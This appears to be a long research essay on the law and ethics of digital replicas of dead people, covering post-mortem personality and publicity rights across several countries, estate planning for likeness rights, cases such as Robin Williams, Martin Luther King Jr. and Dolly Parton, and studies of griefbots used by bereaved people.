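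The judges held that the general right to develop one's personality ends at death. But they also found that the constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and that the state would fail in its duty to protect that dignity if anyone could degrade a person after death. Protection weakens as memory of the dead person fades, so it has no fixed term. In 1989 another federal court protected the painter Emil Nolde against forged pictures bearing his signature, more than 30 years after his death.

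Under this approach, an accurate and respectful replica of Gründgens would probably be lawful, and one that recited Nazi slogans he never spoke would probably not. The usual remedy is a court order to stop. German courts do not award compensation for an insult to the dead, because the person insulted cannot receive the money.

Marlene Dietrich's case added a property right to the protection German law gives a dead person's dignity. She died in 1992, and the producer of a musical about her licensed her name and picture for merchandise, including a special edition of a car. Her daughter, Maria Riva, sued. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial part of the personality right passes to the heirs, who can claim damages for unauthorised use. They must exercise this right according to the dead person's express or presumed wishes.

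German law is unusual in binding heirs to the dead person's wishes. An American heir may license whatever the statute and contracts allow, but a German heir who sells a replica that the dead person had refused exceeds the inherited right. Somebody with standing must notice and object to enforce this limit, which is unlikely if the heir is the only close relative.

The commercial right lasts ten years after death. The court set this limit in a 2006 case about the actor Klaus Kinski, borrowing the period from a 1907 statute that requires relatives' consent to publish pictures of the dead. Dietrich's commercial protection therefore ended in 2002, and only a degrading use of her would now give grounds for a claim.

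### Relatives as guardians in China

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets relatives sue when someone infringes a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. The spouse, children and parents have the first right to sue. If none of them is alive, the siblings, grandparents and grandchildren may sue. The Code sets no fixed term, so protection lasts until the last of these relatives dies. Courts can order an apology and award damages for the relatives' distress.

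Article 994 gives a claim to relatives like the father of the singer Qiao Renliang, who objected when fans animated his son. He wouldn't have needed to show that his son's face had commercial value or that the video was insulting. But he could not have relied on his son's voice alone to stop an avatar, because Article 994 does not list voice. Another article protects living people's voices in the same way as their likenesses, and in 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied it to an AI copy of a voice-over artist's voice. Chinese courts could extend the same reasoning to the dead.

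The rules on human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026 regulate providers. The rules specifically on digital humans were still a draft when Duan, Wang and colleagues wrote their guide for companies that year. A family that wants to sue over a replica still has to rely mainly on Article 994.

### Denmark's delayed law and the gap in data protection

Denmark plans to add a right in a person's face and voice to its copyright act. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes this as a departure from the European tradition, in which rights in voice and image are mainly defensive and people cannot transfer them. Under an earlier draft, summarised by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), no one could make available a realistic digital imitation of a person without that person's consent, and protection would continue for 50 years after death. It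 would cover foreigners as well as Danes. Families would enforce it mainly by reporting imitations to online platforms, which must deal with illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The law was not yet in force in early December 2026. The government missed planned start dates of 31 March and 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a new bill in October and hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Cyprus had already added a right against deepfakes to its own copyright law in March.

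*Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) calls Denmark's copyright-based approach well-intentioned but fundamentally flawed. Copyright rewards people for creating something, and people don't create their own faces. The approach does have a practical advantage, because platforms already have procedures for copyright complaints, so a son can report a video of his dead mother without first proving that it degrades her.

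The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, protects only living people, and its preamble leaves rules on dead people's data to national law. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. China's personal information law lets close relatives view, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise.

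The GDPR still matters for replicas because a dead man's messages also contain information about living people. A company that turns the messages into a chatbot is processing those people's data, such as details of his sister's divorce or his friend's illness. It owes them the usual duties, though it owes the dead man none. A relative who does the same for purely personal use is exempt.

### England and India

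English law gives people no general right to control their own image, even while they are alive. Famous people usually sue for passing off, which means misleading customers into thinking that a celebrity endorsed a product. The singer Rihanna won such a case over a T-shirt in 2013, but the judge stressed that no general image right exists. In 1999 the Court of Appeal refused to let Elvis Presley's American company register his name as a British trade mark for soaps and perfumes, because shoppers who bought Elvis soap did not care who had made it. Families also cannot sue for libel on behalf of the dead.

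Where the law gives no right in a dead person's face, people have to look for other grounds to sue. The 2016 film *Rogue One* recreated Peter Cushing, an English actor who had died in 1994. A film company called Tyburn sued, relying on the law against unjust enrichment and on an agreement in which Cushing had promised not to let anyone recreate him without Tyburn's consent.

Indian judges give living stars strong protection. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a long list of defendants from using AI to exploit the actor Anil Kapoor's face, voice and catchphrase. That same year, the court refused to stop a film based on the life and death of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput, whose father had sued. The judge held that Rajput's rights to privacy and publicity ended when he died.

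### Why the last home matters

American courts usually treat the right of publicity as movable property, so they apply the law of the person's domicile, or permanent home, at death. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962, but her executors told the tax authorities that her domicile was New York, which reduced the tax on her estate. Decades later, the company that had acquired her rights argued that her domicile was California, because California protects the right of publicity after death and New York then did not. In 2012, federal appeals judges ruled against the company, holding it to the executors' earlier claim. New York's later statute does not help the company, since Monroe had been dead for more than 40 years when it took effect.

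After Diana, Princess of Wales, died in 1997, the Franklin Mint sold dolls and plates of her, and her estate sued in California. The court applied English law because her home had been in England. English law does not recognize a right of publicity after death, so the court dismissed the claim. Her estate would face the same problem today if someone made an android of her.

A few places protect the dead regardless of domicile. Indiana does so for 100 years against uses that take place in the state. James Dean's 70 years of protection in California ended in September 2025, but his protection in Indiana lasts until 2055, so a company could lawfully sell an android of him in Los Angeles but be sued for selling one in Indianapolis. The federal bill would reduce such differences, except in states whose older laws it leaves in place.

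| Law | Who has protection after death | How long | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, goods and adverts | People with commercial value | 70 years | At least $750, plus profits |
| California, replicas in films and recordings | People with commercial value | 70 years | At least $10,000 |
| New York | People with commercial value who lived there; performers only for replicas | 40 years | At least $2,000, plus profits |
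| Tennessee | Everyone | 10 years, then while the estate uses it | Damages, profits, criminal penalty |
| NO FAKES bill | Everyone | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | At least $5,000 per work in the May version |
| Germany, commercial use | Everyone | 10 years | Damages or an order to stop |
| Germany, dignity | Everyone | Until memory fades | Order to stop |
| China | Everyone | While a close relative lives | Apology, damages for distress |
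| Denmark, earlier draft | Everyone | 50 years | Removal by platforms |
| England | Nobody | None | None specific to likeness |

### A daughter's chatbot and a film without permission

Suppose the daughter with 30 voicemails and 2,000 texts builds a talking replica of her mother, who died in 2025, and uses it alone at home. Her brother objects.

In California the son has no case under the publicity statute, because their mother's voice had no commercial value. In Germany the 1907 statute covers distributing or publicly displaying pictures, and the daughter does neither, so he would have to show that the replica degrades their mother. A judge is unlikely to find that in a private conversation. In England he has no right in her voice. His best argument in all three places may be copyright, since their mother wrote the texts and her estate owns the copyright. But if the daughter is also an heir,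 the dispute becomes one about the estate.

If she posts a video of the replica online, the brother could probably have it removed in Germany, where the statute requires the relatives' consent for ten years after the death and he counts as a relative. In California and England he would still have no claim based on likeness.

If the makers of *As Deep as the Grave* had used a replica of Val Kilmer without asking him or his family, and if he was domiciled in California, they would have violated the 2025 California law. The exemption for biographical portrayals would not have applied, because it covers people appearing as themselves and Kilmer's replica plays a fictional priest. The $10,000 minimum in damages would not deter most producers, but actual damages could include the fee the estate would have charged.

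His children could object to the use of his image in the German release until 2035. The producers would argue that a film is art, a defence that the sellers of Dietrich merchandise could hardly raise, and the court would have to weigh that defence against the children's objection. A clumsy but dignified performance would probably become lawful after the ten years, but a pornographic one would not.

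In England the family would have a claim only if a poster or credit falsely implied their approval. The studios that own Kilmer's old films could have a claim if the producers had copied footage without a licence. Producers who worked from their own photographs and announced that the family had refused permission would face little legal risk.

### The free-expression objection

Judges raised free-speech objections to the right of publicity early on. In the King case, Justice Charles Weltner of Georgia agreed that the company should not sell its busts of King but warned that an ill-defined right of publicity endangered free speech. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full appeals court to rehear *White v. Samsung*, wrote that "overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it". Parody and commentary depend on evoking real people, and a rule against evoking Vanna White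 restricts much more than the use of her face.

The worry is greater with the dead, because heirs may want to control how history is told. A family with the right to refuse replicas can deny them to every film-maker who would show the dead man's cruelty and allow one to a film-maker who makes him a hero. The *Mephisto* ban kept a serious novel about collaboration out of West German bookshops for years, until another publisher issued it in 1981 and it became a bestseller.

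Supporters reply that replica laws don't restrict telling a dead person's story. Anyone may write a novel about Kilmer or hire an actor to play him, as Oliver Stone hired Kilmer to play Jim Morrison. But a film-maker may not generate a new performance from Kilmer's own face. Chief Justice Bird took a similar position in 1979. She wanted Lugosi's heirs to own the rights to his face on merchandise, yet in a case about a fictional television film on Rudolph Valentino she wrote that the constitution protected the producers.

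The California Supreme Court later turned this into a test. In *Comedy III v. Gary Saderup* (2001), an artist had sold T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, all of them dead. The court held that the Constitution protects a work that adds significant creative elements to a likeness, but not a literal copy made for sale. The drawing was skilful but literal, so the artist lost. The test favours heirs in disputes over replicas, because replica makers usually want the most literal copy they can get. But a replica's script may be wholly original, and courts will have to decide whether that is enough for protection.

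The reply works best when a dead actor is cast in an unrelated part, because a living performer could take the role and the audience would lose no information about the dead person. It is weaker for historical drama. A director who wants a convincing Churchill might use make-up, archive film or a replica, and choosing the replica seems a poor reason to require the family's approval. Exemptions for biographical work address this problem, but New York has narrowed its own. It used to exempt a replica playing the dead performer "regardless of the degree of fictionalization", and now allows only "some degree". Producers cannot be sure how much fictionalization is allowed until a court rules on it.

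Enforcement online may restrict more speech than the statutes do. Under the federal bill, a platform that receives a valid complaint would have to remove the replica as soon as feasible to keep its immunity. If the person who posted it objected, the platform could restore it, but not for at least 14 days. A satirical replica of a dead president that was posted a week before an election and removed after a complaint would therefore not return until after the vote. The version introduced in May set a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false complaint, which may deter some abuse by heirs but won't speed up the return of lawful satire.

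According to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, the Danish draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. This limit concerns deception, as New York's old disclaimer defence did. Since December 2025, a New York producer can be liable even if the credits say that the family refused permission and nobody is deceived. That rule is justified only if the heirs own the performance or the dead person still has a claim to it.

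## What estates and relatives may decide

Where the law treats a dead person's face and voice as property, the rights to them may belong to a bank, a former manager or an investment company rather than a relative.

| Role | Source of the power | What this person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | A will, or a court if there is no will | Can license or refuse replicas while settling the estate, then hands the rights on |
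| Trustee | A trust document | Manages the rights under the trust's terms, often for decades |
| Heir | A will, or the law of inheritance | Owns the rights and can use them freely, unless the will sets conditions |
| Licensee | A contract with one of the others | Can make only the replica the contract describes |

One person can fill several roles. A widow who is executor, trustee and main beneficiary (the person who receives the trust's income) may in practice have nobody overseeing her decisions.

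### A sample clause and how it can fail

A person can leave instructions in a will, a trust or a contract. A will takes effect only at death, and the executor may not read it for weeks. A trust can operate from the day its maker signs it and continue under a series of trustees. A contract binds the company that signed it. Before he died in 2024, for example, the actor James Earl Jones agreed to let Lucasfilm use his archive recordings and AI to keep producing the voice of Darth Vader.

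Suppose a singer puts her right of publicity into a trust with this clause:

> My trustee may license recordings I made during my life. For 25 years after my death, my trustee must not make or license any digital replica of my face, voice or way of speaking. After that, my trustee may license one only if my daughter agrees in writing.

The clause binds the trustee and anyone who gets rights from the trustee. It does not bind a fan who clones her voice at home, because he never agreed to it. The trustee can stop him only if local law gives the trust a right to enforce, so the clause would do very little in England.

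She may also have already transferred the rights. If her record contract allows replicas, the trust receives only the remaining rights. Tina Turner sold the rights to her name and likeness to the music company BMG in 2021, two years before she died. Pophouse, an investor in ABBA's avatar concerts, has since acquired them. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Tina Turner's name, image, likeness and most music catalog rights*, a Pophouse executive would not confirm whether an avatar was coming.

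The word "digital" leaves a gap. A trustee could license an android that has the singer's face in silicone and plays her old recordings, and argue that no part of it is a digital replica.

If a singer sets up a trust to prevent replicas of herself, her children might all prefer the money from allowing them. In many American states, a court can change a trust if every beneficiary agrees and the change does not defeat one of the trust's "material purposes". The singer should therefore state in the trust that preventing replicas is a material purpose, and give somebody outside the family the power to sue to enforce it.

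A total ban can also backfire in Tennessee, where the right can lapse through commercial non-use. If a singer there banned every use for 25 years, the right could end after about 12, and her trustee could no longer enforce it against other people's replicas. The first sentence of the sample clause probably prevents this, because selling her recordings under her name should count as use.

Finally, the daughter may die before the 25 years are up. The lawyer Kathleen Pence, interviewed in *Dolly Parton estate drama shows limits of even careful planning* (Almazora, 2026), recommends naming a successor for any key adviser or trustee. The country singer Dolly Parton died in August 2026, and her trusts lawyer left within a month, according to a lawsuit her company filed.

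### Robin Williams's 25-year ban

The actor Robin Williams died in August 2014. In March 2015, The Hollywood Reporter revealed that he had left the rights to his name, signature, photograph and likeness to the Windfall Foundation, a charity that his legal representatives had set up. He had also barred anyone from exploiting them for 25 years after his death, until August 2039.

Despite the ban, Disney used his voice in a new short film in 2023, after the film-makers approached his estate. The lines were ones Williams himself had recorded as the Genie in *Aladdin* three decades earlier.

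In October 2025, a few days after OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2, Robin Williams's daughter Zelda wrote on Instagram, "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of Dad." She added that it was not what he would want. She had better evidence for this than most relatives, because her father had put in writing a long ban on the use of his likeness. But he wrote it with paid uses in mind, and in 2014 he could hardly have pictured strangers making videos of him for fun.

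Her father's trust was little help to Zelda because the people making the videos had never dealt with the foundation. The foundation might have a claim under California's 2025 replica law, but suing thousands of anonymous users one by one is impractical. Zelda needed the companies that run video generators to block the use of her father's face.

### Getting hold of the messages

For private families, the more basic problem is usually that the dead person's messages are in locked accounts. Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law that ranks the places where someone might have left instructions. A choice made in the platform's own tool, such as Facebook's "legacy contact", comes first, followed by a will or trust. If the person left no instructions in any of these, the platform's terms of service apply.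 If a mother named her sister in a platform's tool for releasing her data and her daughter in her will, the sister's claim to that account comes first.

An executor can read the contents of messages only if the dead person consented to disclosure. Without consent, the platform normally gives the executor only a catalogue of who wrote to whom and when, which is useless for building a persona.

The Act also forbids executors to use their access to "impersonate the user". The drafters probably wanted to stop people from sending emails from a dead person's account. It is less clear whether a first-person griefbot breaks the rule, because it speaks as the dead person but usually to people who know about the death.

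In Germany, heirs can inherit a dead person's social media account. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to give the parents of a dead 15-year-old girl full access to her account, including her private messages. The judges held that her contract with Facebook passed to her parents like any other contract.

Platforms also have rights to users' content. According to the National Law Review, common terms of service let companies store it permanently or for long periods, and X can put account data into long-term training sets. A company may therefore be allowed to use a dead person's messages while the family is still waiting for a court order to get them.

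Relatives who obtain a dead person's photographs and recordings may still not have the right to animate them. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School considers this "deeply unsettled terrain". For example, a widow may own the print of a wedding portrait, while the photographer usually owns the copyright and her husband's heirs own any commercial rights the law recognises in his face. If he left everything to the children of his first marriage, she could own every photograph in the house and still have no right to sell a talking version of him.

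### Haneman's right to delete

In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, Haneman (2025), a University of Georgia professor who specialises in the duties of executors and trustees, proposes that the dead should have a right to the deletion of their data, to prevent unwanted replicas. Somebody such as an executor would have to exercise this right for them. She prefers this to letting people control by will whether anyone may make a replica. She thinks existing law can probably deal with unauthorised commercial replicas.

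A judge could enforce a deletion right without guessing what the dead person would have wanted the replica to say, or investigating what relatives do on their own computers. An order to delete an account is easy to understand and goes to a company that a court can find. The right would also leave film-makers free to portray the dead person.

In 1860 Charles Dickens burned the letters he had received over decades, a bonfire that Schafer, Briggs and colleagues discuss in a paper on privacy after death. He could not burn the letters he had written, because their recipients had them, and more than 14,000 survive. Deleting a dead mother's account likewise does not remove the copies of her texts on her friends' phones, or the old voicemails from which somebody could still clone her voice.

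A company may also have trained a model on the data before a deletion request arrives. *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* (Higa, Bedikian and Costa, 2025) argues that generative AI has made deletion rights much harder to honour than when deletion meant removing a page.

A right to delete also doesn't let people allow some uses of their data and prevent others. A mother may want her grandchildren to read her messages but not to chat with an imitation of her, and deletion forces her to choose between losing the messages and risking the chatbot. Schafer and colleagues argue that people would be more willing to leave data to later generations if their privacy were protected after death, and they want tools that help people choose what to keep. Helping people choose seems a better aim than deleting everything.

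Haneman's proposed right to delete a dead person's data would not have helped Zelda Williams, because the data include her father's films, which nobody would delete. The right suits private people whose messages are in a few accounts and whose executor shares their views. An executor who wants a chatbot of his dead parent has no reason to use it. I think the right would work better alongside enforceable instructions from the person who died than as a substitute for them.

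### When relatives disagree

Close relatives may disagree about a replica. The Chinese tea scholar Zhang Tianfu died in 2017. His son reportedly authorised an AI replica of him, and Zhang's widow objected.

Under Article 994 of the Civil Code, either the widow or the son could sue somebody who misused Zhang's likeness, but the article doesn't specify whether the widow could sue a company that had the son's permission. The Code is clearer about organ donation. If somebody dies without having refused to donate, Article 1006 lets the spouse, adult children and parents decide jointly, in writing, to donate.

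A court could apply the same approach to replicas, which would favour the widow. Requiring agreement makes sense for a replica that a company shows to the public, because the widow would otherwise keep encountering it, but less sense for one that the son keeps at home. Being a son or a widow doesn't show what Zhang wanted in either case, so a court should ask both for evidence of that before it counts votes.

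American estates often settle disagreements by majority vote. In 2014, three of Martin Luther King's children controlled his estate. Martin III and Dexter outvoted their sister Bernice to sell their father's Nobel medal and travelling Bible. Bernice had both, so the estate sued her.

### OpenAI and the King estate

In October 2025, Bernice King and the estate of her father, Martin Luther King Jr., both objected to videos of him that Sora users were generating, some of them crude. She publicly supported Zelda Williams and asked people to stop making videos of her own father too. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced in a joint statement that OpenAI had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

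OpenAI acknowledged strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said families should ultimately control how others use a public figure's likeness. It allowed authorised representatives and estate owners to ask it to prevent Sora users from depicting the dead person.

This gave the estate in weeks what a lawsuit might have taken years to win. However, it was company policy, which OpenAI could change. It was also an opt-out, so the videos appeared before the estate objected. Most families lack the King estate's lawyers and famous name. If the estate and the daughter had disagreed, as they did in 2014, OpenAI would have had to choose between them, and its wording favoured whoever owned the rights.

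### Dolly Parton's voice

Parton planned more carefully than most. Matthews (2026), in *The people now controlling Dolly Parton’s business empire*, reports that she set up a trust in 1997, which was to pass her professional property into a second trust. She's Alive LLC, whose only manager is Parton's longtime manager, Danny Nozell, advises the second trust. Outsiders don't know who has the final say over new licences. Liverance (2026), in *Dolly Parton Said She Never Wanted to Leave Her Things*, reports that her plan was still private in early December 2026, three months after her death.

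Parton seems to have changed her mind about avatars. At a press conference around the time of her 2023 album *Rockstar*, she was asked whether she would consider a virtual show like ABBA's, and she replied that she did not want to leave her soul on earth (*The Independent*, *Dolly Parton uninterested in having her own AI hologram*). In August 2026 she told *People* that she was talking to companies that create avatar performances and that the project was at an early stage (Sugg, 2026, *Dolly Parton working with avatar performance companies amid ongoing ‘health issues’*).

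The later statement should count for more, but it is ambiguous. Parton was ill and had cancelled a run of concerts in Las Vegas. ABBA's members were alive when their avatars took the stage, and she may have wanted an avatar to perform for her only while she recovered, not after her death.

The day after Dolly Parton died, her team listed the avatar show among its upcoming projects. In the announcement, IMG Licensing's *Dolly Parton’s Team Shares Updates on Active Projects* (2026), Nozell assured fans that Parton had "placed her personal stamp" on everything launched through official channels. That may well be true of the dolls, coffee and dog treats on the same list, but it can't be true in the same way of an avatar's performance, because she died before anyone could show it to her.

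Her team promised unreleased music but did not mention cloning her voice. An avatar show doesn't require a voice clone, since ABBA's uses the group's original vocal recordings. New songs in a cloned voice would go further than such a show, and nothing in her interviews or her team's announcement shows that she agreed to them.

Dolly Parton left one dated instruction about her singing. The Straits Times' *How we might hear new Dolly Parton music in the future* (2026) reports that she buried a secret song, "My Place in History", in a time capsule at her Dollywood resort, which nobody is to open until late 2045 or 2046. Her relatives have been cautious. Euronews' *Dolly Parton’s sister criticises 'AI and endless garbage'* (2026) reports that one of her sisters complained online about "AI and endless garbage" after Parton's death. Her niece Danielle, the estate's brand ambassador, said she did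 not want to replace Parton or speak on her behalf, as a talking replica would.

### Whether money makes an estate a poor judge

Nozell's company looks after Parton's commercial interests, and he is also one of the people best placed to know what she wanted. Many estates have this kind of conflict of interest, even when everyone involved is honest. A trustee has a duty to manage the trust's property for the beneficiaries. If the trust document doesn't mention replicas, a trustee who turns down a large offer out of respect for the dead may have to explain the refusal to the beneficiaries who would have received the money.

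Estate tax can add to the pressure on heirs to make money from a dead person's likeness, because they may owe tax on what it could earn. When Michael Jackson died in 2009, his estate valued his name and likeness at $2,105, while the American tax authority at first valued them at $434 million. A judge set the value at about $4.2 million in 2021. Williams's gift to charity removed much of the tax pressure, because charitable gifts are generally free of estate tax.

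In 2018, Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate licensed a recording of his 1968 sermon "The Drum Major Instinct" for a Super Bowl advert for Ram trucks. In the same sermon, King had warned his congregation about advertisers who persuade people to buy cars they can't afford. The estate's representative defended the advert as true to King's message about serving others. The advert used King's own words, but a replica would have given the estate far more freedom, because it could have said things he never did.

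However, an estate with money can pay to enforce its rights. Coca-Cola's advertising agency hired a tribute singer to imitate Johnny Cash in a 2025 campaign, and Cash's estate sued under the ELVIS Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). A poor family could hardly have taken on Coca-Cola. Estates also have a commercial reason to avoid tacky replicas, which can make the name worth less. But Cash's estate complained that it had been neither paid nor asked for permission, so its lawsuit is weak evidence of how Cash himself would have felt about the advert.

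Relatives with no money at stake aren't neutral either. A widower may want his wife's voice back more than any investor does. So a financial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, not to ignore the estate. A diary entry written before anyone made an offer is better evidence than a memory first mentioned during negotiations. An estate is also easier to believe when its position costs it money, as when Mercedes Kilmer refused to put her father in other films.

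People planning their own estates can appoint one trustee to negotiate licences and give someone who receives none of the income a veto over replicas. According to Dougherty (2020) in *Review of Reviews*, the law professor Andrew Gilden has similarly written about the "stewardship" of digital assets instead of their ownership. An unpaid veto holder can still be wrong. A sister who always hated a singer's stage persona might refuse a show the singer would have loved, so the singer should write down what she would like as well as what she wants to forbid.

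## Griefbots and the bereaved

Most griefbots never come before an estate or a court, because mourners make them on their phones and talk to them alone. A griefbot may be bad for the mourner even when the dead person would have approved of it.

A replica is a griefbot when someone who mourns the source person talks to it because of that loss. For *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed a software engineer who had trained a chatbot on his conversations with his late father. The chatbot is a griefbot for him, but it is closer to family history for his daughter, who never met her grandfather. She talks to it on special days, and her father steps in when it can't answer her questions.

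A memorial, such as a grave or a Facebook page in someone's memory, doesn't reply. An archive returns only what the person recorded. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, converses as an invented friend or partner. In one set of interviews, a man who used Replika as a girlfriend after his wife died called it more like a replacement for her. It was not a griefbot, because it didn't imitate her. Another man used the app as a griefbot by having it play his dead half-sister.

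### Letting go and continuing bonds

In 1917 Sigmund Freud described mourning as the slow withdrawal of attachment from the person who has died. Many therapists took this to mean that mourners must let go, and Xygkou and colleagues note that many treatments still aim at closure and detachment. In their 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued instead that healthy mourners often keep a relationship with the dead and adapt it to their new lives. For example, a widow may still ask herself what her husband would have said about a new purchase.

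Therapists who accept this idea sometimes have patients write letters to the dead. Robert Neimeyer, a University of Memphis therapist who worked on the interview study, asks some patients to imagine the dead person sitting beside them, healed of any pain they had in life, according to Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025).

The two views lead to different predictions about griefbots. If mourners must let go, each conversation renews the attachment, and heavy users should recover more slowly than other mourners. If continuing bonds are healthy, a griefbot could help, at least while the relationship keeps changing and leaves room for other people. But not every bond helps. A 2010 study by Nigel Field and Charles Filanosky linked drawing inner comfort from the dead person to personal growth, but it linked seeing or hearing the dead as if they were present to risk factors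 for severe grief. A griefbot might strengthen either kind of bond.

Mary-Frances O'Connor, a clinical psychologist at the University of Arizona, describes grieving as a kind of learning. In her account, the brain encodes a close relationship as everlasting, and the mourner has to learn that the person is gone. In an unpublished study, she and her colleagues asked widows and widowers to track their daily ups and downs. At first, they felt more grief on days when they thought about their spouse than on other days. After two years, most reported less grief than average when they thought about their spouse. If O'Connor is right, mourners can safely go on thinking about the dead, but a lifelike griefbot may make it harder to learn that the person is gone.

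Some of this disagreement is about values. Suppose a woman works, sees friends and sleeps well, and has talked to a griefbot of her brother every Sunday for ten years. Someone who believes mourners should let go of the dead would call her grief unfinished, while a supporter of continuing bonds would not think she needs treatment.

### The University of Colorado study

In June 2026, Manning and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder published a study in which 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50 talked to griefbots. Ten chose a griefbot of a grandparent, and none chose one of a partner or child. Only two of the deaths had happened less than a year before.

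Each participant had two text chats of about 20 minutes, in random order, one with a griefbot that spoke in the first person and one with a griefbot that spoke in the third person and introduced itself as a narrator. One researcher stayed on camera throughout. Another, with the camera off, checked each of GPT-4's replies before passing it on, so participants waited 60 to 90 seconds for an answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a griefbot generates something cruel and nobody is there to stop it.

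Most participants preferred the first-person griefbot. One man felt he was actually talking with his grandfather, and a woman said she was getting the closure she had badly needed. Another woman, whose grandmother had promised to visit her after dying, thanked the griefbot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again.

CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost* reports that the preference for a first-person replica over a narrator held "across the board", but the paper describes exceptions. A woman who had lost her mother preferred the narrator because it felt less like impersonation, and found the first-person version "almost too real". Another participant thought the narrator was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at people instead of with them.

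Tone mattered more than accuracy. One man stopped believing in the replica of his stepfather when it greeted him as "champ", and he nearly called off the session, although the griefbot had the stepfather's background right. A granddaughter accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment, but noticed other Spanish phrases that her grandmother would never have said. One woman found the replies dry and more like emails than texts, and wanted shorter ones with emojis.

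People used griefbots to feel close again to someone who had died, and a wrong pet name disturbs that feeling more than a wrong birth date does. They knew exactly how the person used to address them, but they often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, so they could not have noticed a factual mistake.

One participant who addressed the narrator as a grandparent began, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path." The narrator described what the grandfather would have said, and the grandson replied that it sounded like him. Another participant didn't see the chatbot as a person, "but I still say 'you.'" Manning and colleagues explain that people came wanting to talk to the dead and that a chat window encourages this, whatever pronouns the software uses. Switching to the third person is therefore a weak safeguard for users who might become too attached. It can also put users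 off, as it did the grandson, who disliked the narrator's introduction because it felt as though a stranger had turned up to represent his grandfather.

CU Boulder reports that all 16 participants said they would use such a system again, although some feared relying on it too much. Almost all worried more about their relatives. One woman thought her brother, who was still struggling with the loss, could become addicted.

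These are reactions to 40 minutes with something new. The researchers did not measure anyone's grief before or afterwards, and everyone had volunteered to talk to an imitation of the person they had lost, which many people would not do. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they wouldn't turn to a griefbot after losing their partner, though no one in the Colorado study was mourning a partner.

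### People who use griefbots for longer

Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, who had used chatbots for anything from a week or two to five years. Four had built replicas of the person they had lost. The others used Replika, mostly as a companion. The systems were much weaker than those of 2026, and users complained that the chatbots gave nonsensical replies and lost memories.

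Interviewees valued being able to talk late at night, without being judged, and to return to the same subject as often as they liked. One man used Project December to have the open conversation he had never had with his distant father. He was touched when the simulation offered to pray for him, as his father would have done. Another said he used a simulation of his fiancée to refresh his memory and "connect with" it.

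The researchers had worried that users would withdraw from other people, but many said they still valued their friends and families. A woman who had simulated her father said that talking to friends and family was more effective than the bot, so Scientific American overstates the case when it reports that the mourners rated the bots above even close friends.

Most of Li and Lan's interviewees in China, some of whom had used griefbots for two years, reported emotional relief. One woman felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the griefbot felt to her like forgiveness. "I know it is not real, but it made me feel so better," she said.

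Both studies recruited people who were already using chatbots. Li and Lan's study required a month of use, so a person who tried a griefbot once and found it horrifying would not have qualified. Someone too absorbed in a griefbot to leave the house might not have volunteered for either study.

### No controlled or long-term study

No controlled or longitudinal study of griefbots seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026), a systematic review that also covered online support groups, memorials and virtual reality, included only 30 articles. Until a study compares griefbot users with similar mourners over time, we can't know whether griefbots shorten grief, lengthen it or make no difference.

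Researchers have already run such trials on other grief apps. *Effects and User-Reported Experiences of a Self-Management Mobile Health App* describes one with bereaved adolescents. Some got a self-help app, and the others got a website with about a third of the app's explanations of grief and none of its exercises. The researchers measured symptoms of prolonged grief at the start and after 2, 6 and 12 months. A trial of griefbots could use the same design.

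A comparison group is essential because most people's grief eases with time. *A 1‐year follow‐up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief* found small to moderate falls in symptoms, but it compared users only with their own earlier scores, and some of them would probably have improved without the app. A griefbot company could collect equally encouraging figures from its customers, but they wouldn't show whether the griefbot had helped.

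Supporters often compare griefbots to writing letters to the dead. The comparison makes griefbots sound safe, but it is weak evidence that they work. A review of 169 trials, summarised in epocrates' *Evidence supports psychotherapy for grief relief, but gaps remain* (2026), found moderately strong evidence for individual psychotherapy, but the evidence for other approaches, including writing therapy, was conflicting or insufficient, or showed no benefit.

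### Do griefbots deceive?

Most users in these studies knew they were talking to a program, though critics object that a griefbot deceives mourners by speaking as somebody who no longer exists. Joshua Barbeau told the simulation of his fiancée that he had programmed it so he could pretend to talk to her.

Amy Kurzweil, who helped make the Fredbot chatbot of her grandfather, and the philosopher Daniel Story compare using a griefbot to enjoying fiction. People cry over a character in a film without believing that he exists, and Kurzweil and Story think mourners can likewise talk to a griefbot without believing it is the person who died. One of Xygkou and colleagues' interviewees said much the same about a dead friend: "I just wanted to pretend it was really him."

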